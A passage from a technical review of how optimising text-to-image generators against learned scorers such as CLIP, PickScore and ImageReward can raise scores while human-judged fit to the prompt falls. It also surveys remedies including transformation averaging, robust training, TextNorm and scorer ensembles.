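Best-of-n can still be useful with a scorer this weak. Suppose the scores of good and bad images followed two normal distributions with the same spread. CLIP's 59.5% would then mean that the average good image scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the average bad one. About 43% of the counting images were good. Under this model, the highest-scoring of 16 images would be good about 58% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 256 about 67%. For larger batches to give worse winners, some bad images would have to score much higher than the model predicts.

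The averages also hide some prompts for which bad images usually scored higher than good ones. When the prompt asked for one cat, good images outscored bad ones only 8% of the time with CLIP, 12% with BLIP-2 and 18% with PickScore, compared with 73% with ImageReward. These figures are rough, because there were probably few bad images for such an easy prompt. If they hold, though, choosing the image with the highest CLIP score from even a small batch would have made a bad image more likely.

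The team then picked the best of 16, 64 and 256 images for 90 prompts. In the few examples they chose to show, BLIP-2's picks get worse as the batch grows, some of ImageReward's picks show only part of an object, and CLIP's picks from larger batches look less realistic. People rated the top four images from each batch, but only against the picks of TextNorm, the team's own corrected scorer, from a batch of the same size. Nobody compared the best of 16 with the best of 256. The DALL-E ratings from 2021 are better evidence on whether selection by CLIP helps. They suggest that it does, but not whether a smaller batch would have helped more.

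Kim and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on each scorer, using two methods. One trained the generator for up to 1,000 steps to imitate the ten highest-scoring of 100 images for each prompt. The other used reinforcement learning for up to 500 passes over the prompts. The example images from excessive training match their prompts less well and look worse. Common faults in the trained generators' images included missing objects, unrequested objects, wrong numbers of objects and ignored relations between objects. These faults all reduce human fit, so the examples match over-optimisation much more closely than a loss of beauty would.

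Human raters again assessed the remedy instead of the decline. Three annotators judged 60 sets of images, comparing the generator trained on TextNorm with the original and with those trained on ImageReward and PickScore. After imitation training, TextNorm's images won on matching the prompt about twice as often as the others did. After reinforcement learning its lead was larger, but image quality suffered. No one compared the ImageReward and PickScore generators directly with the original, so we can't tell whether they improved on it by less than TextNorm did or became worse.

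The choice of checkpoint also makes a decline harder to find. For each scorer, the team kept the earliest version of the generator at which the largest number of images outscored the original's. That is a sensible way to choose a generator to use, but people would need to rate later versions too to detect over-optimisation.

### Training curves without raters

Hong and colleagues followed training for longer and used more measures, but almost no human judgement. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on several rewards. These included HPS, the model of human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

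These runs produced the trade-off described earlier between aesthetics and fit to the prompt. The curves for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because its measures began to collapse soon afterwards. Combining HPS with the detector gave smaller, steadier gains. Scores from three broader scorers, including PickScore and VQAScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. Nearly all of these curves come from trained scorers, so a falling curve could reflect the scorer's errors as well as worse images.

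Results were more favourable on another check, in which the language model GPT-4o graded how consistent the generators' images were with prompts from a benchmark called WISE. In seven of eight runs, the trained generator got a higher grade than the original. With the small Janus-Pro, even training on HPS raised the grade from 0.242 to 0.296. The exception was the large Janus-Pro trained on HPS, whose grade fell from 0.434 to 0.416. This difference may arise because a generator that already matches its prompts well has less room to improve and more room to get worse, but the fall is small and the grader is another model.

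The researchers used human judgement to collect 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt, with artifacts such as duplicated limbs or warped objects in only one image. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%) and the faulty one higher in 94. Random guessing would do at least as well about 18% of the time. A separate aesthetic scorer did worse than chance, with 84 right and 118 wrong. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, with 133 right, 62 wrong and 7 ties. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

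So HPS would do little to stop a generator from drifting towards such faults. The pairs don't show that training on HPS causes the drift, or that the faulty images match their prompts less well. (The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra scorer for such faults.)

Other recent reports of declines rely on the researchers' own inspection of the images. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a training run where the reward kept rising while image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with heavily oversaturated colours. *HPSv3* (2025) reports less of this kind of failure when training on a newer preference model than on three older ones. Both reports mainly concern how the images look, so they are weak evidence about how well people think the images match the text.

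Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, trained generators to write legible text in images and found that image quality fell. Their human check covered 30 prompts, each labelled once by one of the researchers. They point out that this damage is easy to see because a reward for legible text doesn't measure the rest of the picture. PickScore scores the whole image, so a generator trained on it can move away from its original range of images while still producing attractive ones, and people may not notice.

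### Richer images with lower scores

A low CLIP score doesn't necessarily mean a poor image. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, had a language model add details of style, lighting and setting to 800 plain prompts, then made images from both versions with six generators. For all six, the images from the richer prompts had CLIP scores 0.007 to 0.029 lower, but a trained aesthetic scorer rated them higher. ImageReward and PickScore also gave them lower scores every time, so training on human preferences had not removed the problem.

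The researchers explain this in terms of information. Let $I(v;t)$ be the information that image $v$ shares with text $t$, and $I(v|t)$ the image's extra information, such as texture and atmosphere. They suggest that CLIP's score behaves roughly like

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the text contains one unit of information and two images both include it. The image with one extra unit scores $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, and the image with three extra units scores 0.50 because it has more details that the text doesn't mention. This is more an analogy than a derivation. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, and its real scores are well below these numbers, but the analogy does predict the direction of the change.

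It is less certain that people prefer the richer images. The team built a large set of image triplets, each with two images that people had compared and a third generated from an enriched prompt. CLIP scored the human favourite above the other compared image in 64.3% of cases. It scored the third image above the favourite in only 52.8%, which the team considers near random. But the team assumed that the third image was the best and didn't ask people to rank it. Even if people do like it more, they may not think it matches the original prompt better. Someone who asked for a bird on a branch may feel that a misty forest at dawn fits the request less well, in which case CLIP's lower score would be right.

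If the explanation is correct, a search could raise CLIP's score by stripping out detail. The images would be less beautiful, but people would still find that they matched the prompt, at least for a while. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score, the damage was much greater. The generator's score on GenEval, the automatic check of objects and their properties, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Its success rate with a single requested object fell from 0.99 to 0.38, which people would be very likely to notice.

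The team calls this run a crash. It would count as over-optimisation only if the CLIP score was still higher than at the turning point, but the paper leaves this generator out of its comparison of scores. If the score also collapsed, the training broke the generator rather than over-optimising it. The 2026 study *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* trained on CLIP's score for only 400 steps and found no such crash. A second measure of text match rose along with the score. The 2025 training lasted 3,000 steps. A turning point between 400 and 3,000 steps would explain the different results, but so would different training settings.

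Pushing up a score can also change details that the prompt leaves open. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used gradient ascent on the starting noise of three fast generators. Their prompts described people at work, such as a doctor in a hospital, without giving race or gender. They began with noise that produced a person from a particular group, raised the score and classified the new image.

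When the search used CLIP, an average of 36.2% of the starting images of Asian, Black and Latino people became images of White people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 89.2% for HPS. Some change would happen with any target, since the figure was about 20% even when the search only added fine detail to the image and used no learned scorer. In a separate test with prompts that did specify race and gender, raising PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

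Trained classifiers made all these judgements, and the one for race and gender used CLIP's own image embeddings, so it may share some of the scorer's errors. The changes of race also don't make the images fit their prompts any worse in people's judgement, because a picture of a White doctor matches "a photo of a doctor" as well as a picture of a Black doctor does. People who rated only the fit would find nothing wrong, even though the search had replaced the person in the picture.

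### A decline that people could see

Some human tests have found that images improve as the reward rises. In the blind test in *Z-Reward*, people preferred the trained generator's images. During that training, the scores for realism and beauty rose quickly at first, while the score for text match rose more slowly, so people may have preferred the final images more for their looks than for their fit to the text. *RewardSDS* (2025) measured fit separately by having fifty people rate how well each image matched its text on a scale from 1 to 5. This was to check that a higher ImageReward score had not made the match worse. However, the images came from competing methods, not from successive stages of one search.

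The clear case of a decline comes from *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026), which studied image generators that can also answer questions about images. Such a model can score its own output. It generates an image, then checks whether the image matches the prompt, and the strength of its "yes" is the score. The scorer uses the model's internal representation of the image, so the program doesn't have to render the picture.

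In the version of the training closest to training on CLIP, the scorer's weights stayed fixed while the generator changed. In all five runs, the generator's own score rose while the average score from HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. GenEval fell by 7.6 points, and DPG-Bench, a second test of prompt matching, fell by 3.0. In the other version, the scorer shared weights with the generator, so each training step could also change the scorer. GenEval then fell by 9.4 points and DPG-Bench by 3.9.

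In a blind paired rating on 100 prompts, people judged that the images matched their prompts less well. Both conditions for over-optimisation therefore hold, since the score rose while people's ratings of the match fell.

The study also helps to rule out a bad scorer and damage from training in general as explanations. The fixed scorer's ranking of images initially had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reward models, whereas a bad scorer would have disagreed with the other measures from the start. The correlation fell to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its original state. To test whether training in general damaged the generator, Chen and Pan trained it on a different reward, which measured how well the model, given the prompt, could remove noise that they had added to its own images. This reward did not involve judging whether the image matched the prompt. GenEval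 then fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, even though the images became much less varied than in the main runs.

The images that people marked down were coherent, varied and within the normal range of the original generator, unlike the static from a pixel search. Their content didn't match the prompt. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Someone who checked for strange colours or extra limbs without reading the prompt would have passed both pictures.

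It is unclear how far this carries over to CLIP, which scores the finished picture and makes its own kinds of error. A paired rating also can't show when the image's fit to the text, as judged by people, began to fall. It may have risen first, or it may have fallen from the first step.

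## Scoring many transformed copies of the image

Many searches score randomly altered copies of a picture instead of the picture itself. An adversarial image often depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, which a slight tilt or change of colour can disrupt, whereas an ordinary picture of a cat still looks like a cat after such changes. Scoring altered copies requires no new scorer or human ratings, but a search can still find images that keep a mistakenly high score after the alterations.

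### How the averaging works

At each step, the program makes $k$ copies of the current picture and alters each one at random, for example by cropping, tilting or recolouring it. CLIP scores every copy against the prompt, and the search uses only the average of the $k$ scores. Each step uses new random alterations, so the search can't fit the picture to one fixed set. At the end, the user gets the picture without these alterations.

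Liu and colleagues call the averaged score AugCLIP:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[s(x',y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(x'_i,y)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot|x)$ is the distribution of altered copies of the picture $x$, and the program draws $x'_1,\dots,x'_k$ from it. A gradient search differentiates the average score of these copies through the alterations, with respect to $x$. Scoring takes about $k$ times as long as for a single picture.

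Suppose a picture of a dog scores 0.18 for "a photo of a cat", and its transformed copies also average 0.18. An exploit would raise the original picture's score by 0.24, but it works in only one transformed copy in ten, so it raises the average by just 0.024. Turning the dog into a recognisable cat would raise the original picture's score by only 0.10, but nine tenths of that gain remains after the transformations, so the average rises by 0.09.

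| Picture | Plain score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dog with the exploit | 0.42 | 0.204 |
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.27 |

A search on the average score would choose the cat instead of the exploit, which a search on the plain score would choose. Adding the exploit to the cat could still raise the average slightly, to about 0.29, which matters when the exploit takes up room in the picture.

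In the earlier example of an exploit that displaces recognisable content, the highest-scoring picture kept only 22% of that content. If the exploit survives in one transformed copy in ten and the real content keeps its full score, the highest-scoring picture keeps 79%. The search leaves the exploit out completely only if the exploit survives in fewer than about one copy in 23.

Teams have altered the copies in different ways. Fernando and colleagues used random projective transformations, which redraw a picture as if seen from an angle. They say they transformed the picture at every evaluation but don't mention averaging, so each score may have come from a single copy. Tian and Ha averaged over random crops of their triangle pictures. Crowson and colleagues took many random crops, then flipped, slanted and recoloured them and added noise. Liu and colleagues recoloured, shifted and resized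 their copies and blanked out random patches.

### From a dog to a cat

Liu and colleagues compared the plain and averaged scores in a search that started from a picture of a dog and used the prompt "A photo of a cat". The search varied the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so it could produce only pictures that BigGAN can generate.

When the search optimised the plain score, the score rose but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. When it optimised the averaged score, the dog quickly became a white cat. The averaged search also raised the plain score about as much as the plain search did, but the plain search did not raise the averaged score as much as the averaged search did.

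We would expect this asymmetry if the plain search had found an exploit. An image that really shows a cat scores well both before and after it is altered, while a fragile exploit raises only the unaltered image's score. A program can therefore check a finished picture by scoring newly altered copies of it. If the copies score much lower than the original, that is a warning sign, though copies that score well could still contain a sturdier exploit.

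The dog-to-cat test is a single example that the team chose to show. The team also reports that the averaged score withstood the one-step attack that had easily raised a photograph's plain score. But that attack is weak, and a search of hundreds of steps has many more chances to find an error.

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 30,000 captions from COCO, in which a model had to pick the right caption for each image from a list of 100. They used CLIP and an older image-text model that their search had not used. For comparison, they included real photographs and images from two other systems: BigSleep, an earlier program that also searches BigGAN with CLIP, and DM-GAN, a generator trained using the older model.

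| Images | Right caption picked by CLIP | Right caption picked by the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |

CLIP matched BigSleep's images to their captions more often than it matched real photographs, but the older model usually failed to match them. The older model matched images from FuseDream, the team's own program, nearly as often as it matched photographs. This suggests that much more of FuseDream's CLIP score reflected a real match between image and caption. DM-GAN did best with the model used in its own training. Scoring above real photographs is therefore weak evidence of quality when the scoring model was also the optimisation target.

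FuseDream's improvement can't all be attributed to averaging, because the program also tries 10,000 random starting points, keeps the best few and searches among mixtures of them. The figures come from trained models, and people might have judged the match between image and text differently.

### Resistance to exploits or steadier steps

Liu and colleagues argue that averaging the score over altered copies makes it much harder to exploit, because a misleading change must raise the scores of most copies at once, not just one. They add that the alterations do little harm to a real match between image and text, since CLIP learned from images with many different colours, views and positions.

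Crowson and colleagues emphasise noise instead. They found that gradient steps computed from a single image are erratic. The main content of a picture survives most alterations, so averaging over many altered copies should keep the useful part of each step and reduce the rest. Tian and Ha give both reasons, writing that their crops prevent overfitting and make the search more stable.

The two ideas overlap. Suppose the slope from copy $i$ is $u+v_i$, where $u$ is common to all copies and $v_i$ is peculiar to that one. The average over $k$ copies is

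$$u+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i$$

If the $v_i$ are independent and average to zero, the typical size of the second term shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. With 32 copies, it is less than a fifth of its size with one. This makes each step steadier and removes much of what a fragile exploit depends on. A plain search always scores the untransformed image, and the part specific to that image may change little between steps. The search can then follow that part for many steps and build up an exploit.

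Two tests could help show whether scoring many transformed copies works by steadying the search's steps or by making the score harder to exploit. The first would score one randomly transformed copy at each step, making the steps more random than in a plain search. If only steadiness matters, the pictures should be worse than the plain search's. If resistance to exploits matters, they should match the prompt better, because no exploit can rely on one exact arrangement of pixels. The second would keep the plain score and take much smaller, steadier steps, which should produce a cat unless the search is climbing towards an exploit.

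Nobody seems to have run these tests with human ratings, but the existing evidence favours resistance to adversarial images as the main reason for better pictures. In the dog-to-cat test, the plain search raised its score easily, so erratic steps can't have been its main problem. DeepMind's evolutionary search didn't follow slopes, and the plain score of an unchanged picture is the same every time. Random transformations could therefore only make its tournaments noisier, yet Fernando and colleagues say the transformations limited the adversarial images.

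Fort and Lakshminarayanan make a more detailed comparison using the prompt "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". Changing the pixels directly gave an image that looked like pure noise. When they added random pixel noise during the search, a hint of structure appeared. Adding small random shifts as well produced recognisable shapes of Cambridge buildings. These additions make individual steps more random unless the program averages many draws, so this result also points to resistance. However, the comparison covers only one prompt, and the team judged the images by eye.

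Noise reduction is still a good reason to use many copies instead of one. Even if random alterations provide most of the protection against exploits, a search that draws only one copy per step may need far more steps to make the same progress.

### Exploits that survive the alterations

Averaging over random alterations is also an established way to make adversarial images. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it as expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when a camera saw them from a new angle, so the researchers looked for images that would go on misleading a classifier. In simplified form, they looked for an altered image $x'$ that solves

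$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))\big]$$

while staying close to the original image. Here $T$ is the chosen set of random transformations, $t$ is one of them, and $P(y\mid t(x'))$ is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label $y$ after the transformation. The program draws new transformations at each step and follows the slope back through them, just as a gradient search on AugCLIP does. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes images made in this way that still misled a classifier after rescaling, rotation and added noise. Other researchers used the method to design misleading patches that work when printed.

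So exploits can survive averaging, but an image search won't necessarily produce them. An attacker has to keep the picture close to the original, so they can't turn a dog into a real cat and can only raise the score for "cat" with an exploit. FuseDream had no such limit and could draw the cat, which was apparently easier than finding an exploit that worked in most copies. A search limited to small changes, such as edits to a photograph, is closer to the attacker's case.

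The choice of alterations matters too. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used expectation over transformation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with alterations that included JPEG compression and cropping followed by rescaling. The resulting images still misled the classifiers after every tested alteration except cropping and rescaling, even though the attack had included that one. The paper suggests cropping and rescaling changes the overall structure of an image too much. If the same is true of CLIP, cropping may be especially good at blocking fine pixel exploits.

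Averaging the score over transformed copies offers less protection against exploits made of visible shapes and colours. A picture with orange stripes on green leaves but no tiger keeps those colours when the program tilts it, and most crops will contain some of both. Averaging therefore seems best suited to searches that can vary pixels freely, and less useful for a drawing program that can't produce fine noise.

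One of DeepMind's drawings may contain a visible exploit of this kind. Fernando and colleagues removed the marks from a picture for "apple" one at a time to see which removals lowered the score most. The important marks included the main apple and the leaves and trunk of a tree, but also two purple marks with no obvious connection to an apple. If the team made this picture after it adopted random transformations, the purple marks raised the score despite the transformations.

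### Side effects of the alterations

When the score is averaged over small crops of an image, a search can raise it by repeating the subject. Suppose a cat sits in one corner of a picture, and each crop shows a quarter of the picture. Crops that include the cat score 0.28 and the others score 0.18. If 40% of the crops include it, the average is 0.22. Putting a cat in every corner raises the average almost to 0.28, although the prompt asked for only one cat. A single large cat might score equally well, so the search may either enlarge the subject or repeat it.

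Crowson and colleagues recognised that a crop might remove an important object, but they say this caused no problems in practice. In their example images, affine changes (shifting, rotating, stretching or slanting the picture) reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates. Perspective changes made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and added noise helped separate the subject from the background. These are the team's own judgements from looking at a few pictures.

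*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) uses a penalty to discourage a related fault, in which several images are stacked on top of one another. It makes images with three CLIP models together and gives the phrase "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3, so images resembling that phrase score lower. Repetition isn't always due to cropping, however. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated features raised a classifier's confidence even when the search scored the whole picture.

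*Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares alterations used in training a program that edits pictures of faces and animals to match unusual descriptions such as "Green Lipstick". Yu and colleagues trained versions of the program with perspective changes, affine changes, random crops or no alterations. In the two examples they show, perspective changes worked best and cropping helped very little. When the edit was supposed to change the colour of a dog's tongue, the version trained with crops turned the dog's eyes green. They attribute cropping's poor results to the close-up views it produces, and suspect that perspective changes help because CLIP has learned how the same object looks from different angles.

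Thirty volunteers also ranked the team's method against three others. For faces, its average rank for matching the description was 1.69, with 1 being the best. StyleCLIP, which directly raises the plain CLIP score, averaged 2.73. But the team's method also used a different training objective and an extra network, and the volunteers didn't rank versions of it with different alterations. The study supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the altered copies contributed.

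Averaging also makes a search less sensitive to anything that the alterations change. If the program flips half of its copies left to right, a picture and its mirror image have the same expected score. The score then doesn't favour putting the cat on the left for "a cat to the left of a dog", or writing a word forwards instead of backwards. Strong recolouring likewise weakens the preference for a red car over an orange one. These alterations are harmless for "a photo of a cat" but can remove some of the details in a more specific prompt.

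### Lucky draws

Random alterations make the score noisy, so the worse of two pictures may win a comparison because its copy got a crop or angle that raised its score. Suppose one picture's true average is 0.01 higher than the other's, and the scores of altered copies vary around each average with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are normally distributed, the worse picture wins about 36% of comparisons that use one copy of each. Averaging 32 copies of each reduces this to about 2%.

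DeepMind's program limits the effect of lucky scores by scoring both pictures again in every tournament. A picture that wins by luck keeps its place, but it needs to be lucky again in its next tournament. If the program stored each picture's first score instead, a lucky score would keep counting in later tournaments. Applying the same random alterations to both pictures also reduces the effect of luck, because neither picture gets an easier set.

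Luck matters more in best-of-n selection. With the same spread and 32 copies per picture, the best of 10,000 equally good pictures would appear to beat the average by about 0.014. Rescoring the top candidates with fresh copies removes this false advantage. Like the independent errors discussed earlier, this luck makes a search less efficient but doesn't by itself lower human fit.

### Thirty-two views and a more robust scorer

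Croce and colleagues tested how much averaging the score over transformed copies helps an ordinary CLIP model. They compared that model with versions given extra training to resist adversarial changes. Each search started from a nearly uniform grey image and altered it to increase its similarity to a text prompt.

Without altered copies, ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the robust versions produced clearly recognisable features of the prompt. When each step used 32 altered views of the image, with random colour changes, shifts and blanked-out patches, ordinary CLIP also produced recognisable images. The robust versions still produced better ones, with much less fine-grained noise.

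Averaging therefore seems to remove many, but not all, of the errors that a pixel search exploits in ordinary CLIP. How much it contributes is uncertain, because the searches without altered views ran for 500 steps, while those with them ran for 1,000 steps and used a different optimiser. The team compared the images by eye and didn't ask raters how well they fitted their prompts.

Croce and colleagues kept the direct search for their main experiments because they wanted to see what the scorer itself responds to. Averaging the score over 32 views in effect creates a different scorer, so a recognisable picture made this way doesn't show that CLIP's score for a single image is any safer to optimise.

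### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan added a further change to their search for the Cambridge prompt. Instead of adjusting one full-size grid of pixels, they built the picture from layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

$$x=x_0+\sum_{r=1}^{224}\operatorname{rescale}_{224}(P_r)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting image and $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, which the program enlarges to full size. The 1 × 1 layer tints the whole picture, the 2 × 2 layer tints four large patches, and later layers add finer detail. The search adjusts all the layers together. With this change, the image of Cambridge became fully recognisable.

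The layers change which pictures the search reaches first, although the 224 × 224 layer alone could still produce any picture, including pure noise. Changing one pixel of the 2 × 2 layer changes roughly 112 × 112, or 12,544, pixels of the full picture together. If the score's slope for each of those pixels has size $m$, the total is $12{,}544m$ when the signs agree but only about $112m$ when they are random. A change that helps across a whole region therefore affects the coarse layers much more strongly than fine noise does, so the search draws broad shapes and colours sooner.

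The approach can also edit an existing picture. When the search started from a painting of Isaac Newton and the prompt was "Albert Einstein", "Queen Elizabeth" or "Nikola Tesla", it changed mainly the face. The researchers say that people and two commercial AI models could recognise each result, but they report no ratings. Combining random noise, shifts and several resolutions seems to steer a pixel search towards recognisable pictures better than noise and shifts alone.

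Scoring many transformed copies can still produce misleading images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a similar method to alter a picture of a turtle so that commercial models would take it for a cannon. Their attacks also worked on models that the search had not used, including GPT-4.

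## Changing, correcting or combining scorers

Averaging over transformed copies leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Researchers have also tried to fix the scorer itself by retraining it, correcting its output, combining it with others or replacing it. Each resulting scorer has its own errors that optimisation can exploit. Adversarial images made for the old scorer therefore reveal little about how well the new one resists optimisation, which can only be tested by running a new search against it.

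### Training on perturbed images

Robust training aims to stop tiny pixel changes from moving the score much. At each step, a program looks for the small change to a training image that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the encoder to give a good answer despite that change. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, retrained CLIP's image encoder this way:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)$$

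Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, and the loss $L$ grows as the cosine between image and caption falls. The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that most lowers the score of a true pair, and the outer step raises that score again. A limit of 1.5 on the length of $\delta$ allows an average change of about 1/255 per pixel value. Ganz and Elad kept the changes this small and the retraining short because they feared CLIP would otherwise forget much of what it had learned.

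Croce and colleagues used a method called FARE for some of their robust models. It needs no captions. Training keeps the embedding of a perturbed image close to the embedding $f_0(x)$ that the original CLIP gave the clean image, by reducing

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f_0(x)-f(x+\delta)\|^2$$

This protects the score for every prompt, because if all embeddings have length 1 and a change moves the image's embedding by a distance $r$, its cosine with any text embedding can change by at most $r$.

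Robust training also brought CLIP closer to human judgement. In the test of which of two pictures was more similar to a third, two robust versions of ViT-B/32 agreed with people 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. The attack that cut the ordinary version's agreement to zero reduced theirs only to 72% and 79%. However, the robust versions classified ordinary images less accurately, and larger perturbations still made them fail completely.

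A search against the robust scorer gives better pictures too. Ganz and Elad tried it in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts curves by following the slope of CLIP's score. Without transformed copies, ordinary CLIP produced nothing meaningful, and two other image-text models picked out the right caption for only 2% and 1% of its drawings. So drawing with curves instead of pixels wasn't enough to prevent adversarial images. With the robust scorer, the program made drawings that fitted their texts. When both scorers used transformed copies, the robust scorer's drawings were still better than ordinary CLIP's.

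Robust training covers only small changes to ordinary images, while a thousand-step search can produce an image that differs from any photograph by much more than 4/255. The training also does not penalise visible exploits, such as an image with a tiger's colours but no tiger. Croce and colleagues leave for future work the use of robust scorers to guide image generators, and *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) concludes that making realistic images with CLIP models will require more advanced techniques.

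### Moving images and texts closer together

Freiberger and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They took the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, a vector $\Delta$ that points across the modality gap, and shifted every embedding along it:

$$f'=f-\lambda\Delta,\qquad g'=g+\lambda\Delta$$

This halves the distance between the two averages when $\lambda=0.25$, a value chosen to keep CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images as high as possible.

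Multiplying out the new product gives a likely reason why it works:

$$f'\cdot g'=f\cdot g+\lambda\,f\cdot\Delta-\lambda\,g\cdot\Delta-\lambda^2\|\Delta\|^2$$

For a given text, the last two terms are the same for every image, so if we ignore the rescaling to length 1, the shift adds a bonus of $\lambda\,f\cdot\Delta$. This bonus is larger for images deep in the region where natural images lie. An adversarial image whose score came from moving out of that region towards the texts would receive a smaller bonus.

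The table shows the share of real photographs from 25 ImageNet classes that each adversarial image outscored. The last column is for new images made by running the same searches against the shifted scorer.

| Search | Old image, ordinary CLIP | Old image, shifted CLIP | New image, shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Bounded gradient steps | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
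| Evolution | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The repair yields a real improvement on the new images, but a much smaller one than on the old images, where it looks almost perfect. The new images also outscored 49% to 77% of the photographs on ordinary, unshifted CLIP, so it would be a poor independent check on them.

Another of the team's repairs failed the same test outright. They retrained CLIP on ImageNet and added two images to every batch, one of random noise and one adversarial, both labelled with a special token for unnatural images. An evolutionary search kept updating the adversarial image as the weights changed. After training, noise and the original adversarial image scored low, but a search from scratch found an image that scored about as high as the average real photograph.

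The team also trained a separate network to filter out adversarial images before CLIP scores them. The filter distinguished images made by the bounded search from ordinary photographs with 99% accuracy. However, the adversarial images used for training and testing came from the same search method, which did not take the filter into account. A search that maximised CLIP's score minus the filter's output would be a harder test.

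### Comparing the prompt with near misses

CLIP's score can rise because an image fits the prompt better or because it fits many texts better at once. TextNorm, the correction by Kim and colleagues, separates the two by also scoring the image against contrasting prompts. If $x_0$ is the requested prompt, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the contrasting ones and $y$ is the image, the corrected score is

$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

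Suppose the prompt is "a photo of two dogs", the only contrast is "a photo of three dogs", and $\tau=0.01$. The scores below are invented.

| Picture | Score for "two dogs" | Score for "three dogs" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dogs | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Two dogs | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Grey blur | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The picture of three dogs has the higher plain score, but the picture of two dogs has a much higher corrected score because it is the only one that fits the request better than the alternative. An exploit that added 0.1 to both of a picture's scores would not change its corrected score.

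The correction would also work against the noise-like image that matched ten famous paintings. With the other nine titles as contrasts and the same $\tau$, that image gets only about 0.18 for "Mona Lisa", while the real painting gets almost exactly 1.

The grey blur shows how the correction can fail. It hardly matches either prompt, but it gets the highest corrected score because it fits "three dogs" even less. A search can therefore raise the corrected score by making the image fit the contrasting prompts worse, without making it fit the requested one better. More contrasting prompts would help, as long as they are similar enough to the requested one to be plausible alternatives.

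Kim and colleagues used simple rules or a language model to write the contrasts. PickScore alone gave a good image a higher score than a bad one 76.4% of the time, averaged over all their prompts. Contrasts from a language model raised this to 78.0%, and combining scorers as well raised it to 82.2%, so most of the gain came from the combination. Randomly chosen contrasts lowered PickScore's figure to 64.1%. The researchers tuned the method's settings on the same labelled images, which may have inflated these figures slightly.

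In the human comparisons described earlier, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on fit as it lost, but its images lost quality under reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the labels used to choose TextNorm's settings mainly concerned fit, and reinforcement learning optimised for fit more strongly.

### Combining scorers

An image that exploits one scorer may not exploit another. The simplest combination averages the scores. Kim and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty when the scorers disagree:

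$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the $k$ scores. Suppose two scorers give an adversarial image 1.0 and 0.4, and both give a good picture 0.65. The adversarial image has the higher average, 0.70, but with $\lambda=1$ the penalty lowers it to 0.61, below the good picture. If both scorers gave the adversarial image 0.95, the penalty would be zero and the image would rank well above the good picture.

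How much averaging helps depends on how far the scorers' errors go together. If each scorer's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average error has variance

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, two scorers reduce the variance to 0.75 and ten reduce it to 0.55, but no number of scorers can bring it below 0.5. Image scorers probably do share many errors, because several are built on CLIP. PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences, and the aesthetic scorer that Hong and colleagues tested uses CLIP's embeddings.

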